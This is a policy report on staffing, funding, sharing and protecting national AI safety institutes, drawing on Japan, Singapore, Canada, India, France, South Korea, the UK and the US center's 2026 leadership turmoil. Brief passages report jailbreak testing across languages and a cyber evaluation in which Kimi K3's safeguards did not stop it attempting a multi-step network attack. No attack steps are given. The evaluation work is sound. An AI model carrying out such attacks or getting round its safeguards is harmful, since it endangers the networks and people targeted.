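Some jobs at the UK institute don't require vetting, and a director can keep it that way by dividing the work. In the cyber team, uncleared engineers could build the practice network from publicly known flaws, find the set-up that gets the best performance from a model and run the ordinary tests. Two cleared specialists could then copy the software to a secure system, add secret details about real attacks and run it again. They would tell the engineers in general terms what to fix, for example that the model had lost track of its passwords halfway through. A named official should approve what the specialists pass back.

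Under this division, uncleared engineers cannot examine a failure that occurred on the secure system, and the cleared specialists may not understand the software well enough to explain it. The institute therefore needs a few people who are good at both jobs, and should start vetting them as soon as they accept an offer.

### A researcher with unvested shares

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's property, over several years. Suppose a researcher has spent three years at a developer that granted her 12,000 shares, vesting evenly over four years. At $100 a share, she owns 9,000 shares worth $900,000, and the other 3,000, worth $300,000, have not vested. The UK institute offers her a job at £145,000 a year and wants her to test the developer's next model.

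She would normally lose her unvested shares when she resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. The institute has to find out whether her employer has offered to let her keep the shares, for example by treating the job as unpaid leave so that they keep vesting, or by promising to restore them if she returns. Either offer would make $300,000 depend on the goodwill of a company she is testing, so she should give up any such offer in writing before she starts.

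The company could instead release her shares early as a farewell present. She would then no longer depend on the company, but she might feel grateful to it. Under US ethics rules, an official who receives an unusual payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer may have to recuse themselves for two years, and a British institute could reasonably apply the same period.

Her 9,000 vested shares are the larger problem. If a critical report cut the share price by 5%, she would lose $45,000. She should agree to sell, but employees of a private company often have to wait for a sale that the company permits. Hogarth's arrangement, with the price fixed at the date of appointment, would work if she could find a buyer on those terms. A promise to give later gains to charity would solve only part of the problem, since she would still bear any losses. Until she sells, she should not test any frontier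 model, including those of rivals, but she can maintain practice networks or train colleagues.

Once a new hire from an AI developer has sold her shares in it, she can test other companies' models, but she should not test her former employer's for a year after joining. If the test team needs her knowledge of how those models work during that year, it can send her factual questions in writing and copy the developer, so that she does not reveal trade secrets or quietly influence the result. In the second year she can join the tests of those models, but a colleague with no link to the company should repeat the most important parts and sign the report.

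A staff member who joined from industry for two years may want to go back when her term ends. She should tell the institute as soon as a developer approaches her, and stop work on all unreleased models if she decides to talk to it. The institute could then keep her on full pay for three months while she writes up her methods and trains her successor. That would cost about £36,000 in salary, and by the time she left, the developers would probably have released many of the models she had confidential information about.

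## Building an institute with few staff: hosts, partners and shared testing

A government that can afford only 20 posts could not staff even the sample cyber team of 22. Governments with small budgets have tried four main arrangements. Japan draws on its ministries and agencies, Singapore uses a university, Canada pays outside researchers, and India links existing laboratories through a central office.

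### Japan: staff from ministries and agencies

Japan opened its institute in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research and technology bodies. The Cabinet Office leads the council that sets policy, and the secretariat works inside IPA, a government technology agency that is one of the five bodies. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, compared with about 60 at the US center. The report gives no budget.

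A July presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists Akiko Murakami as both its executive director and the group chief data officer of Sompo, an insurance company. Sharing a senior executive with a company can give a small institute experience it could not otherwise afford. Sharing one with an insurer is also less risky than sharing one with an AI developer, though Murakami should stay out of any test that affects Sompo's business.

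The institute has published a lot for its size, including guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality and incident response, and a handbook for companies that appoint a chief AI officer. Its staff help write international standards, and more than 30 organisations have joined its working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool, along with its code and test data.

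But in March 2026 the institute still listed in-house evaluation among its future plans, and was only about to start building the set-up it needed to test frontier models for misuse. Its thirty people, in six teams, had produced plenty of advice for companies, but as a result they seem to have done less of the testing that the UK and US institutes treat as their main work. By July the institute had regrouped into three teams, one of them for evaluation and research.

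The Japan AI Safety Institute attributes some of its difficulties to being a "virtual organization". Its partners have different computer systems and rules for handling information, and several layers of committees slow its decisions. Civil service pay makes hiring harder. In December 2025 the cabinet approved a plan to double the staff immediately, and JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister wants about 200 people. More staff will not remove the committees, so a founder who copies this model should let the director approve tests alone. The founder should also get every partner to accept one set of information rules before the first staff member starts.

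### Singapore: a university host

In May 2024 Singapore gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, which Nanyang Technological University had hosted since 2022. The government's digital regulator and its research foundation provided the centre's start-up money of S$50 million (about US$37 million). The university employs the researchers, so the government did not need to create a new employer or new pay scales.

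The S$50 million overstates Singapore's spending on AI safety because the centre also works on privacy technology. For the same reason, it is hard to say how many staff work on AI safety. The institute has led joint tests with other countries, and in 2026 it published advice on testing a complete AI system, such as a bank's chatbot, instead of only the underlying model.

Universities are poorly suited to secret work because their researchers expect to publish and many of their staff and students come from abroad. A government that chooses a university host needs another body, perhaps a defence laboratory, for classified tests. It also needs a contract that lets ministers request urgent tests, because academics are also busy with teaching and research grants.

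### Canada: a small office that funds research

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years (roughly US$7 million a year). According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a dedicated office inside the ministry handles policy and foreign partners, while the researchers work elsewhere. The note does not give the office's headcount.

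The money reaches researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that awards grants to academics, and the National Research Council, a government laboratory. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) puts the funding for CIFAR's programme for the institute at C$27 million, which is more than half of the institute's original budget. CIFAR chose ten short projects in June 2025 and two longer ones that November. The National Research Council had begun 13 projects for the institute on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents.

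Grants are cheap compared with staff posts. The Logic reported that longer projects could receive up to C$700,000 over two or three years. Over two years, that is about US$250,000 a year, which is a little over half the estimated cost of one post at the US center and may support several graduate students.

The disadvantage is that the office cannot order a grant holder to stop other work and test a newly released model. The institute funds research on autonomous agents, but according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told a parliamentary committee that it had a very small budget and no mandate to monitor such agents.

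The government has since moved towards more testing. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the institute's ability to conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". In December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, the institute received another C$2 million for cyber defence research (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). A founder who starts with grants should keep at least one small team on the payroll, so that the institute can run its own tests when ministers need an answer.

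### India, France and South Korea: hubs and single hosts

India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub with spokes. The hub is an office in the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities and other partners, which employ the researchers. By the end of 2025 the mission had chosen 13 safety projects, eight of them before India announced the institute. The 13 projects cover problems such as deepfakes, bias and removing unwanted data from a trained model.

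The mission's original five-year budget set aside ₹204.6 million (about $2.5 million) for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2% of the total. At the UK institute's cost per post, that would pay for about seven people for one year. The hub can reach many laboratories at little cost, but it has even less control over their time than Canada's office has over the National Research Council's time. Partners that study different problems also cannot replace a team that can test one model thoroughly.

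France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), created in January 2025, brings together the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The economy ministry and the office that coordinates defence and national security steer it jointly. France created no new legal entity, so the partners keep their own staff and budgets. This arrangement suits a government that already has good public laboratories, and the cyber agency can handle secrets that a university could not.

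South Korea placed its institute in one host, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and planned a team of about 30 when the institute opened in November 2024. A law in force since January 2026 gives it a statutory basis. The staff share an employer, computer systems and a director, which avoids much of the trouble Japan describes. This looks like the best of the arrangements to copy for a government that wants its own testers but cannot afford its own payroll and procurement departments.

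### What institutes can share

Small institutes can also save work by dividing it between countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India is not a member, although the network met there in February 2026. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

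Software is the easiest thing to share. Besides the UK's Inspect, Singapore has a similar platform called Moonshot, and Japan has its own tool. Japan had a reason to build a separate one, because it wanted to help companies follow Japanese guidelines. A new institute should adopt an existing platform so that its engineers can spend their time writing test questions that nobody else will.

Institutes can also share methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance for outside evaluators, completed that year. The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and get the best performance from a model.

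The network's first joint exercise showed why institutes need to check whether their results are comparable. In October and November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, testers from the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, three public tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge. They used both Inspect and Moonshot, met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. The teams could then discuss how these choices had affected their results.

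A second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams tested two models that anyone can download, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Both people and another AI model graded the answers.

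The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so a fully automated test could have missed unsafe answers. The teams also learned that translators must adapt prompts to the local culture, because a literal translation may not test the same thing. No single institute could easily have produced these findings. Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which shows that a country can cover the languages of its immigrant communities as well as its official ones.

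The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which can plan and use tools. The work was divided by risk, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading on cybersecurity. The teams concentrated on how to run such tests, so the results are little help in judging which models are dangerous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists all the participants in the second and third exercises, and the US is not among them in either.

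If an institute has eight testers and lends two of them to a joint exercise for two months, it uses about 4% of its testing time for the year. A set of tested prompts in its own language is worth that much time, but several exercises a year would start to displace the work its ministers want.

### What has to stay national

None of the three exercises seems to have depended on an unreleased model. Access agreements are hard to share because each normally covers only the institute that signed it. The UK's loss of early access to an Anthropic model in September 2026 also shows that a large institute cannot guarantee results to its partners. Small institutes therefore make their own agreements. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, and Canada's has one with the Canadian developer Cohere.

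Governments share classified information mainly with countries they already exchange secrets with. In October 2026, the UK and Canada agreed to send sensitive reports on AI through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Only four of the network's ten members belong to that alliance. A government outside it cannot count on receiving the most sensitive British or American findings.

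Sharing staff has been slow even between these two allies. Their 2024 agreement, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, promised measures to support secondments and gave Canada a share of the UK institute's priority access to public computing. The 2026 agreement mentions only "exploring" staff exchanges. A founder is safer planning without foreign secondees until they have start dates.

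In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives practical rules. Evaluators can publish how they built a test without releasing questions about making weapons. They can send successful attacks on a model's safeguards to the developer and trusted governments, but should not publish them. They should also hold back many of their test questions, because developers may train later models on anything published.

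Countries will still judge the same result differently. If a model is good at exploiting old, well-known software flaws, a country that has just updated its hospitals' computers can accept that risk more easily than one whose hospitals still run ten-year-old systems. Foreign testers can measure the model, but each country needs someone who knows its own hospitals' systems to judge the risk.

### Do small institutes spread experts too thinly?

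One argument against small institutes is that testers are scarce. Japan already struggles to hire them, and every new institute looks for the same people. Each institute also needs a director, security staff and someone to deal with developers before it can test anything. If ten countries each hire two cyber specialists, none of them has the six-person team that the sample clause assumes for one model. Developers may also refuse to give an unreleased model to ten institutes, because it could leak from any of them. A shared international body would avoid some of these problems. Canada has proposed a global technology stability board, but in December 2026 its AI minister would not say whether other governments had agreed to create it.

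A few large institutes working alone would miss some problems. A tester in London is unlikely to notice that a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu. Small institutes can also repeat each other's tests and catch mistakes. A minister who receives a foreign report needs an adviser who understands how the testers produced it.

The evidence favours small institutes that do work others leave undone, and the language exercise is the best example so far. The evidence for having ten general-purpose institutes is much weaker, and Japan's experience suggests that a broad list of tasks can delay testing for years.

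### An allocation of 20 posts

A founder with 20 posts could divide them as shown below. The columns for 10 and 50 posts show how the priorities change with size. All three assume that a host provides payroll, legal advice, procurement and buildings.

| Work | 10 posts | 20 posts | 50 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Engineering | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Policy liaison | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 1 | 2 | 4 |
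| Management and operations | 2 | 3 | 7 |

In an institute with 20 posts, six of the eight testers can work on one model at a time, while the other two check whether foreign results hold in the country's own languages. Two engineers look after the software and computing, and two build national test questions. One liaison officer works with ministers, one with developers and one with the network. The security staff protect the models and the test data. The remaining posts are a director, an operations manager and a delivery manager.

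At the costs per post estimated for the UK institute and the US center, this would cost $7 million to $9.1 million a year. Canada's original budget would have covered roughly the lower figure if none of it had gone to outside research.

An institute this small benefits a good deal from a host that handles payroll, procurement and legal work. If the institute had to do this work itself, it might need three more people, and taking them from testing would leave five testers, too few for the six-person team. Turnover also reduces testing capacity. On the earlier assumptions about vacancies and training, eight testers who each stay four years do the work of about seven, and eight who stay two years do the work of barely six.

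The founder then has to remove tasks from the mandate.

| Task | Decision | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test released models in national languages | Keep | – |
| Test one risk of special national concern, such as fraud | Keep | – |
| Explain foreign findings to ministers | Keep | – |
| Test three models at once for cyberattacks | Drop | Larger institutes, with advice from the national cyber agency |
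| Run secret tests for weapons risks | Drop | A defence laboratory or an ally |
| Write technical standards | Drop | The national standards body |
| Award research grants | Drop | The research council |
| Help companies adopt AI | Drop | The economy ministry |

Before ministers approve the list, they should know that a country outside the main intelligence alliances may have no ally to run its weapons tests. With 50 posts, the institute could take back the cyber duty, which would use almost half its staff. With ten, it could not assemble a full test team and should concentrate on language checks and advice.

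An institute with few staff also has to limit the work it does itself. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with a light test. Suppose a health ministry wants to let hospitals use a new chatbot. Two testers could spend two days asking it about medicine doses in English and in the national language. If its answers are dangerous in only one language, the full team takes over for two weeks. If nothing looks wrong, the institute sends the ministry a short note that includes what it did not test.

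An institute of this size should also train a second person for every essential job. If one of its two security specialists resigns, a developer may stop sharing models until someone fills the post.

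## Protecting leadership, reporting lines and publication

Losing a director can delay an institute's work, whatever its size. The US center lost two directors in about three months in 2026, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Much of what the public knows about these events comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts do not always match the government's.

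### The US center in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Slashdot, quoting The Washington Post, reported that he started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's unnamed sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, also reports that Burns was out within days. It cites a Commerce official who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The official did not attribute the decision to the White House.

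His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term. When the center announced new testing agreements in May, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wide release. The order also directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports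 while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied this, and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The first senator to object was Budd (2026), a Republican, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

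During the pause, NIST (2026) still released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. Six days later it released the US center and UK institute's joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The order may have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited press reports that the center had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had given it that task.

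Fall resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but in April the department introduced Fall as "the next Director", and its published statement did not mention a short term. Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but the July reports describe Fall's departure as a resignation.

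Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center still did not have one.

Members of Congress kept asking for explanations. In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration which officials evaluate a model's risk, which decide whether to restrict it, and what role the center plays. Ten days later, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the changes of director and the blocked reports. In November, the White House still did not respond to the Associated Press' specific questions about the center.

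By then the White House had taken a closer interest in the center's work. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 12 October The Information reported the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. CNA added that the three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and that Lutnick had invited those two about six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, Kratsios and Cairncross became involved at about the time Fall replaced Burns.

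Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. In late November NIST still described the center as coordinating with the White House science office and several other agencies, and did not mention White House supervision. An informal reporting line is hard for outsiders to assess because nobody has published its limits. Staff may not know whether a request from the White House is advice or an order.

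### What each institute's tests changed

The biggest American decision about a model in 2026 came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. According to the five senators, the administration later described the original concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards.

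The center was well placed to judge how serious a jailbreak was, but its tests seem to have had little influence on the order. According to Transformer, Fall received a briefing on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

The tests may have mattered more when the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to the Daily Signal. Anthropic had an interest in quoting a favourable result, and the center had published no report to check it against. When a government stops its testers from publishing, the company they tested may be the only public source for the results.

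Sources also disagree about the center's overall influence. In July, Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reported that the White House had made the center's work one of its main ways of judging which models are a big step up in hacking and other abilities. This can fit with Transformer's account, since officials may rely on the center to rank models and still decide what to do about them for other reasons.

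The evidence for the UK institute's influence is clearer. Transformer counted the flaws that developers' safety documents, called system cards, credit each institute with finding. The UK institute had several and the US center had none. Developers have little reason to invent a flaw and credit an outsider with finding it, so each credit is good evidence that a test was useful.

The absence of a credit is much weaker evidence. The US center may have reported flaws that developers fixed without crediting the center. Classified findings would not appear in a system card, and neither would a useful result that found no problem, such as evidence that a feared model was no better at hacking than the previous one. The comparison shows that the UK institute has more visible influence on developers, but not how large the real difference is.

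NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a better view of the US center's work because both institutes contributed and the results are public. The testers reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers noted that the network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

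They published these results a week after the model's launch and four days before its developer's deadline for releasing it for public download. A hospital or power company could therefore learn about the danger before criminals had their own copies. Three weeks later, Khanna used the findings to ask the Commerce Department how it would prevent attacks with such models. There is no public sign that the department changed its policy, but he could not have asked such a precise question without the report.

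### Who leads the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute has two leaders of equal rank. According to its June 2026 advertisement for a director, the chief research officer leads on science and the director leads on policy, national security and operations. They are jointly responsible for strategy. Having two leaders protects the institute if one leaves, but the founding document should also specify which of them decides when they disagree about publishing a result. This should normally be the chief research officer.

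The director has limited job security. The institute expects the director to stay for at least three years, but neither side is bound by this. The post also had a long interim appointment, which began in September 2025 when the government chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. The government advertised for a permanent director nine months later, and Henry de Zoete was in the post by September 2026.

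The institute also has a direct link to the prime minister through Jade Leung, who is both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. At the end of November the institute wrote to Andy Burnham about growing AI risks, and around the same time he gave it new international work. The timing does not prove that one led to the other, but few testing bodies can expect so much attention from a prime minister.

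This closeness has risks. An adviser who helps design the government's AI policy has a personal stake in findings that support it. If the prime minister has promised that a company's model is safe enough for the health service, that adviser may find it awkward to approve a report showing that the model leaks patients' records. Access that depends on one adviser can also disappear when the prime minister changes.

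The link to intelligence creates a different conflict. GCHQ protects British networks but also spies on foreign ones, and it sometimes keeps software flaws secret so that it can use them. An intelligence agency might similarly want to keep a way around a foreign model's safeguards, while the institute would want the developer to fix it. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The institute could guard against it with a written rule requiring it to tell developers about serious flaws unless a minister approves an exception.

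### Which safeguards would have helped

None of the usual safeguards would have prevented everything that happened to the US center.

| Safeguard | What it might have changed in the US in 2026 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, with removal only for a stated cause | The government would have needed a reason to replace Burns | The director resigns under pressure, or a court allows the dismissal |
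| Deputy with full authority | Someone who knew the work could have taken over in July | The government replaces the deputy too |
| Duty to publish, with a security exception | Officials would have had to justify withholding each report | Officials call everything a security matter |
| Outside scientific board | Independent experts could have objected in public | The government dismisses the board |
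| Direct line to the legislature | Congress could have learned about the June order from the center | The majority party takes no interest |
| Independent audit | Auditors could have compared public reports with the test results | The audit comes a year too late |

A fixed term offers little protection on its own. The director of the National Science Foundation quit with more than a year of his six-year term left, according to Chemistry World's *Trump-appointed US science agency director resigns*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that in 2026 the government dismissed members of the foundation's board who had six-year terms. No rule limited the reasons for dismissing people from these posts. The head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who had no fixed term, lost her job after less than a month. AIP (2026) noted that she had reportedly disagreed with the health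 secretary over vaccine policy and scientific independence.

A rule that allows removal only for misconduct or neglect of duty is stronger, but American courts may strike it down. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a rule for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. The Court left some room to protect lower-ranking officials who have limited duties and no role in making policy. A director who only tests models would therefore have a better claim to protection than one who can also block a release, which is another reason to keep testing and enforcement separate.

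A deputy is easier to arrange. A founder should name a senior scientist in advance who can sign reports and access agreements from the day the director leaves, rather than leave those duties to someone like Raman, who runs all of NIST as well as the center. *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Raman promised at his confirmation hearing to deliver the administration's AI Action Plan. The promise was ordinary for a nominee, but it means that the person now responsible for unwelcome findings is also responsible for carrying out the president's plan.

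The founding document should also limit how long anyone can serve as acting head. US law generally limits acting service to 210 days in posts that need Senate confirmation, but the center's director does not need confirmation. A founder could set the limit at six months, after which the deputy gets the job unless the minister has appointed someone else.

The duty to publish needs the most careful wording. It could read:

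> The institute will publish a summary of each evaluation within 30 days of the model's release. The director may leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal a developer's trade secrets, and may delay the summary while the developer fixes a serious flaw. Any other official who wants to withhold a summary must give the director a written reason, which expires after 90 days unless renewed. Every three months the institute will publish how many summaries it has withheld and which office asked it to withhold each one.

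The strongest argument for the June pause is that reports on American models could show foreign governments which ones are worth stealing. The government was also setting up a new classified process, and a short pause while it decided what to keep secret would have been reasonable. Under this clause, officials could still have paused publication, but they would have had to give their reasons in writing, and the pause would have ended in early September unless someone renewed it.

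The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much an institute can publish under such a rule. The testers published scores, the number of attempts and the limits of the tests, but no instructions that would help someone repeat an attack. Criminals could learn from the report that the model's safeguards were weak, but they could have found this out anyway by downloading the model, and defenders needed the warning first.

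A scientific board is more useful if ministers do not choose all its members. A national academy could appoint some and a legislative committee the others, on staggered terms. The board should see unpublished reports, so a few members need security clearances. It should also be free to publish its disagreements with the institute. Members who own shares in AI companies or work for them would need the same restrictions as the testers.

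Founders can model the institute's line to the legislature on what the UK institute has already done. In September de Zoete wrote to the chair of a Commons committee to say that his institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. In the US, members of Congress had to ask about the center's blocked reports after reading about them in the press, and the administration has no general duty to answer letters from individual members. Founders can require the director to tell a named committee within five working days when an official blocks a report, so that the director does not have to decide whether speaking up is worth the risk.

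An auditor could choose ten evaluations a year and compare the raw results with the first draft and the published version. This would show whether somebody had softened a conclusion between drafts. In the US, the best choice is the Government Accountability Office, because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. An audit would come too late to protect a particular report, but officials who expect one may be less willing to ask for changes.

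A founder who can secure only two of these safeguards should choose the duty to publish and the deputy. Both take effect automatically, whereas the others depend on a dismissed director going to court or on a board or committee deciding to act.

### The case for staying close to power

Supporters of the White House reporting line can argue that an independent report protects nobody if no decision-maker reads it. They can point to the June decision on Anthropic, when the center had the technical knowledge but people with the president's attention settled the matter. If the center's leaders work alongside Kratsios and Cairncross, they have a better chance of taking part in the next such decision.

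Being closer to the centre of government might also bring an institute more money. The UK institute was promised more money three months after it moved to the Cabinet Office. But its dispute over access to American models happened after the move and before the promise, and may have done more to convince ministers. In the US, Trump had requested a larger budget for the center before its reported move to the White House. Congress decides the amount, so White House support can only lead to a larger request.

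Under the American plan, three of the center's leaders would report to Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly told the center to stop publishing. Moving them would leave fewer experienced people to run the tests at a small center with no permanent director. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published by the Brennan Center, a legal research group, argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests makes its oversight of AI harder to trust.

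Founders can get much of the benefit by separating advice from findings. One senior person from the institute can work in the head of government's office, explain results and pass on requests for tests. Someone else, with no political role, should approve the reports. The UK does something similar with official statistics. Ministers can see some figures up to 24 hours before publication, but statisticians decide what to publish. An AI institute could give ministers longer to prepare, perhaps a week when a finding affects hospitals or banks, without letting them change the finding.

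### Warning signs

An acting director is normal for two or three months, because a good search takes time. After six months, candidates may have refused the job, or the government may prefer a leader it can easily replace. Both explanations were worth considering for the UK AISI's nine months under an interim director, as they were for the US center's vacancy, although AISI had a second leader and was still publishing test results in July 2026.

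A gap in publication is more worrying if the institute does not explain it. Someone may also be deciding which findings the public can see if an institute reports only on foreign models or drops a topic it used to cover. The center's July reports fit this pattern, but two reports are too few to show that it is a policy.

Decisions made without the institute's findings are harder to spot. A legislator can ask the minister which tests officials consulted before they restricted or approved a model, and when they received the results. If the minister cannot name any tests, or the results arrived after the decision, the institute probably had little influence.

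Senior staff may leave simply because they are offered better pay or their contract ends, as many do after two years. But if a chief scientist, a director and a head of testing all leave within a few months, that suggests a common cause, especially if they do not go to AI companies. The outside board should interview each of them, because former staff may tell independent scientists things they would not tell the minister who might give them a reference.

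As a quick check, anyone outside government can compare the year's major model releases with the institute's published evaluations. In late November the US center's website still featured its July assessment of GLM-5.2 as news, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all launched important models since then. The center may have tested them all, but the public could not tell.
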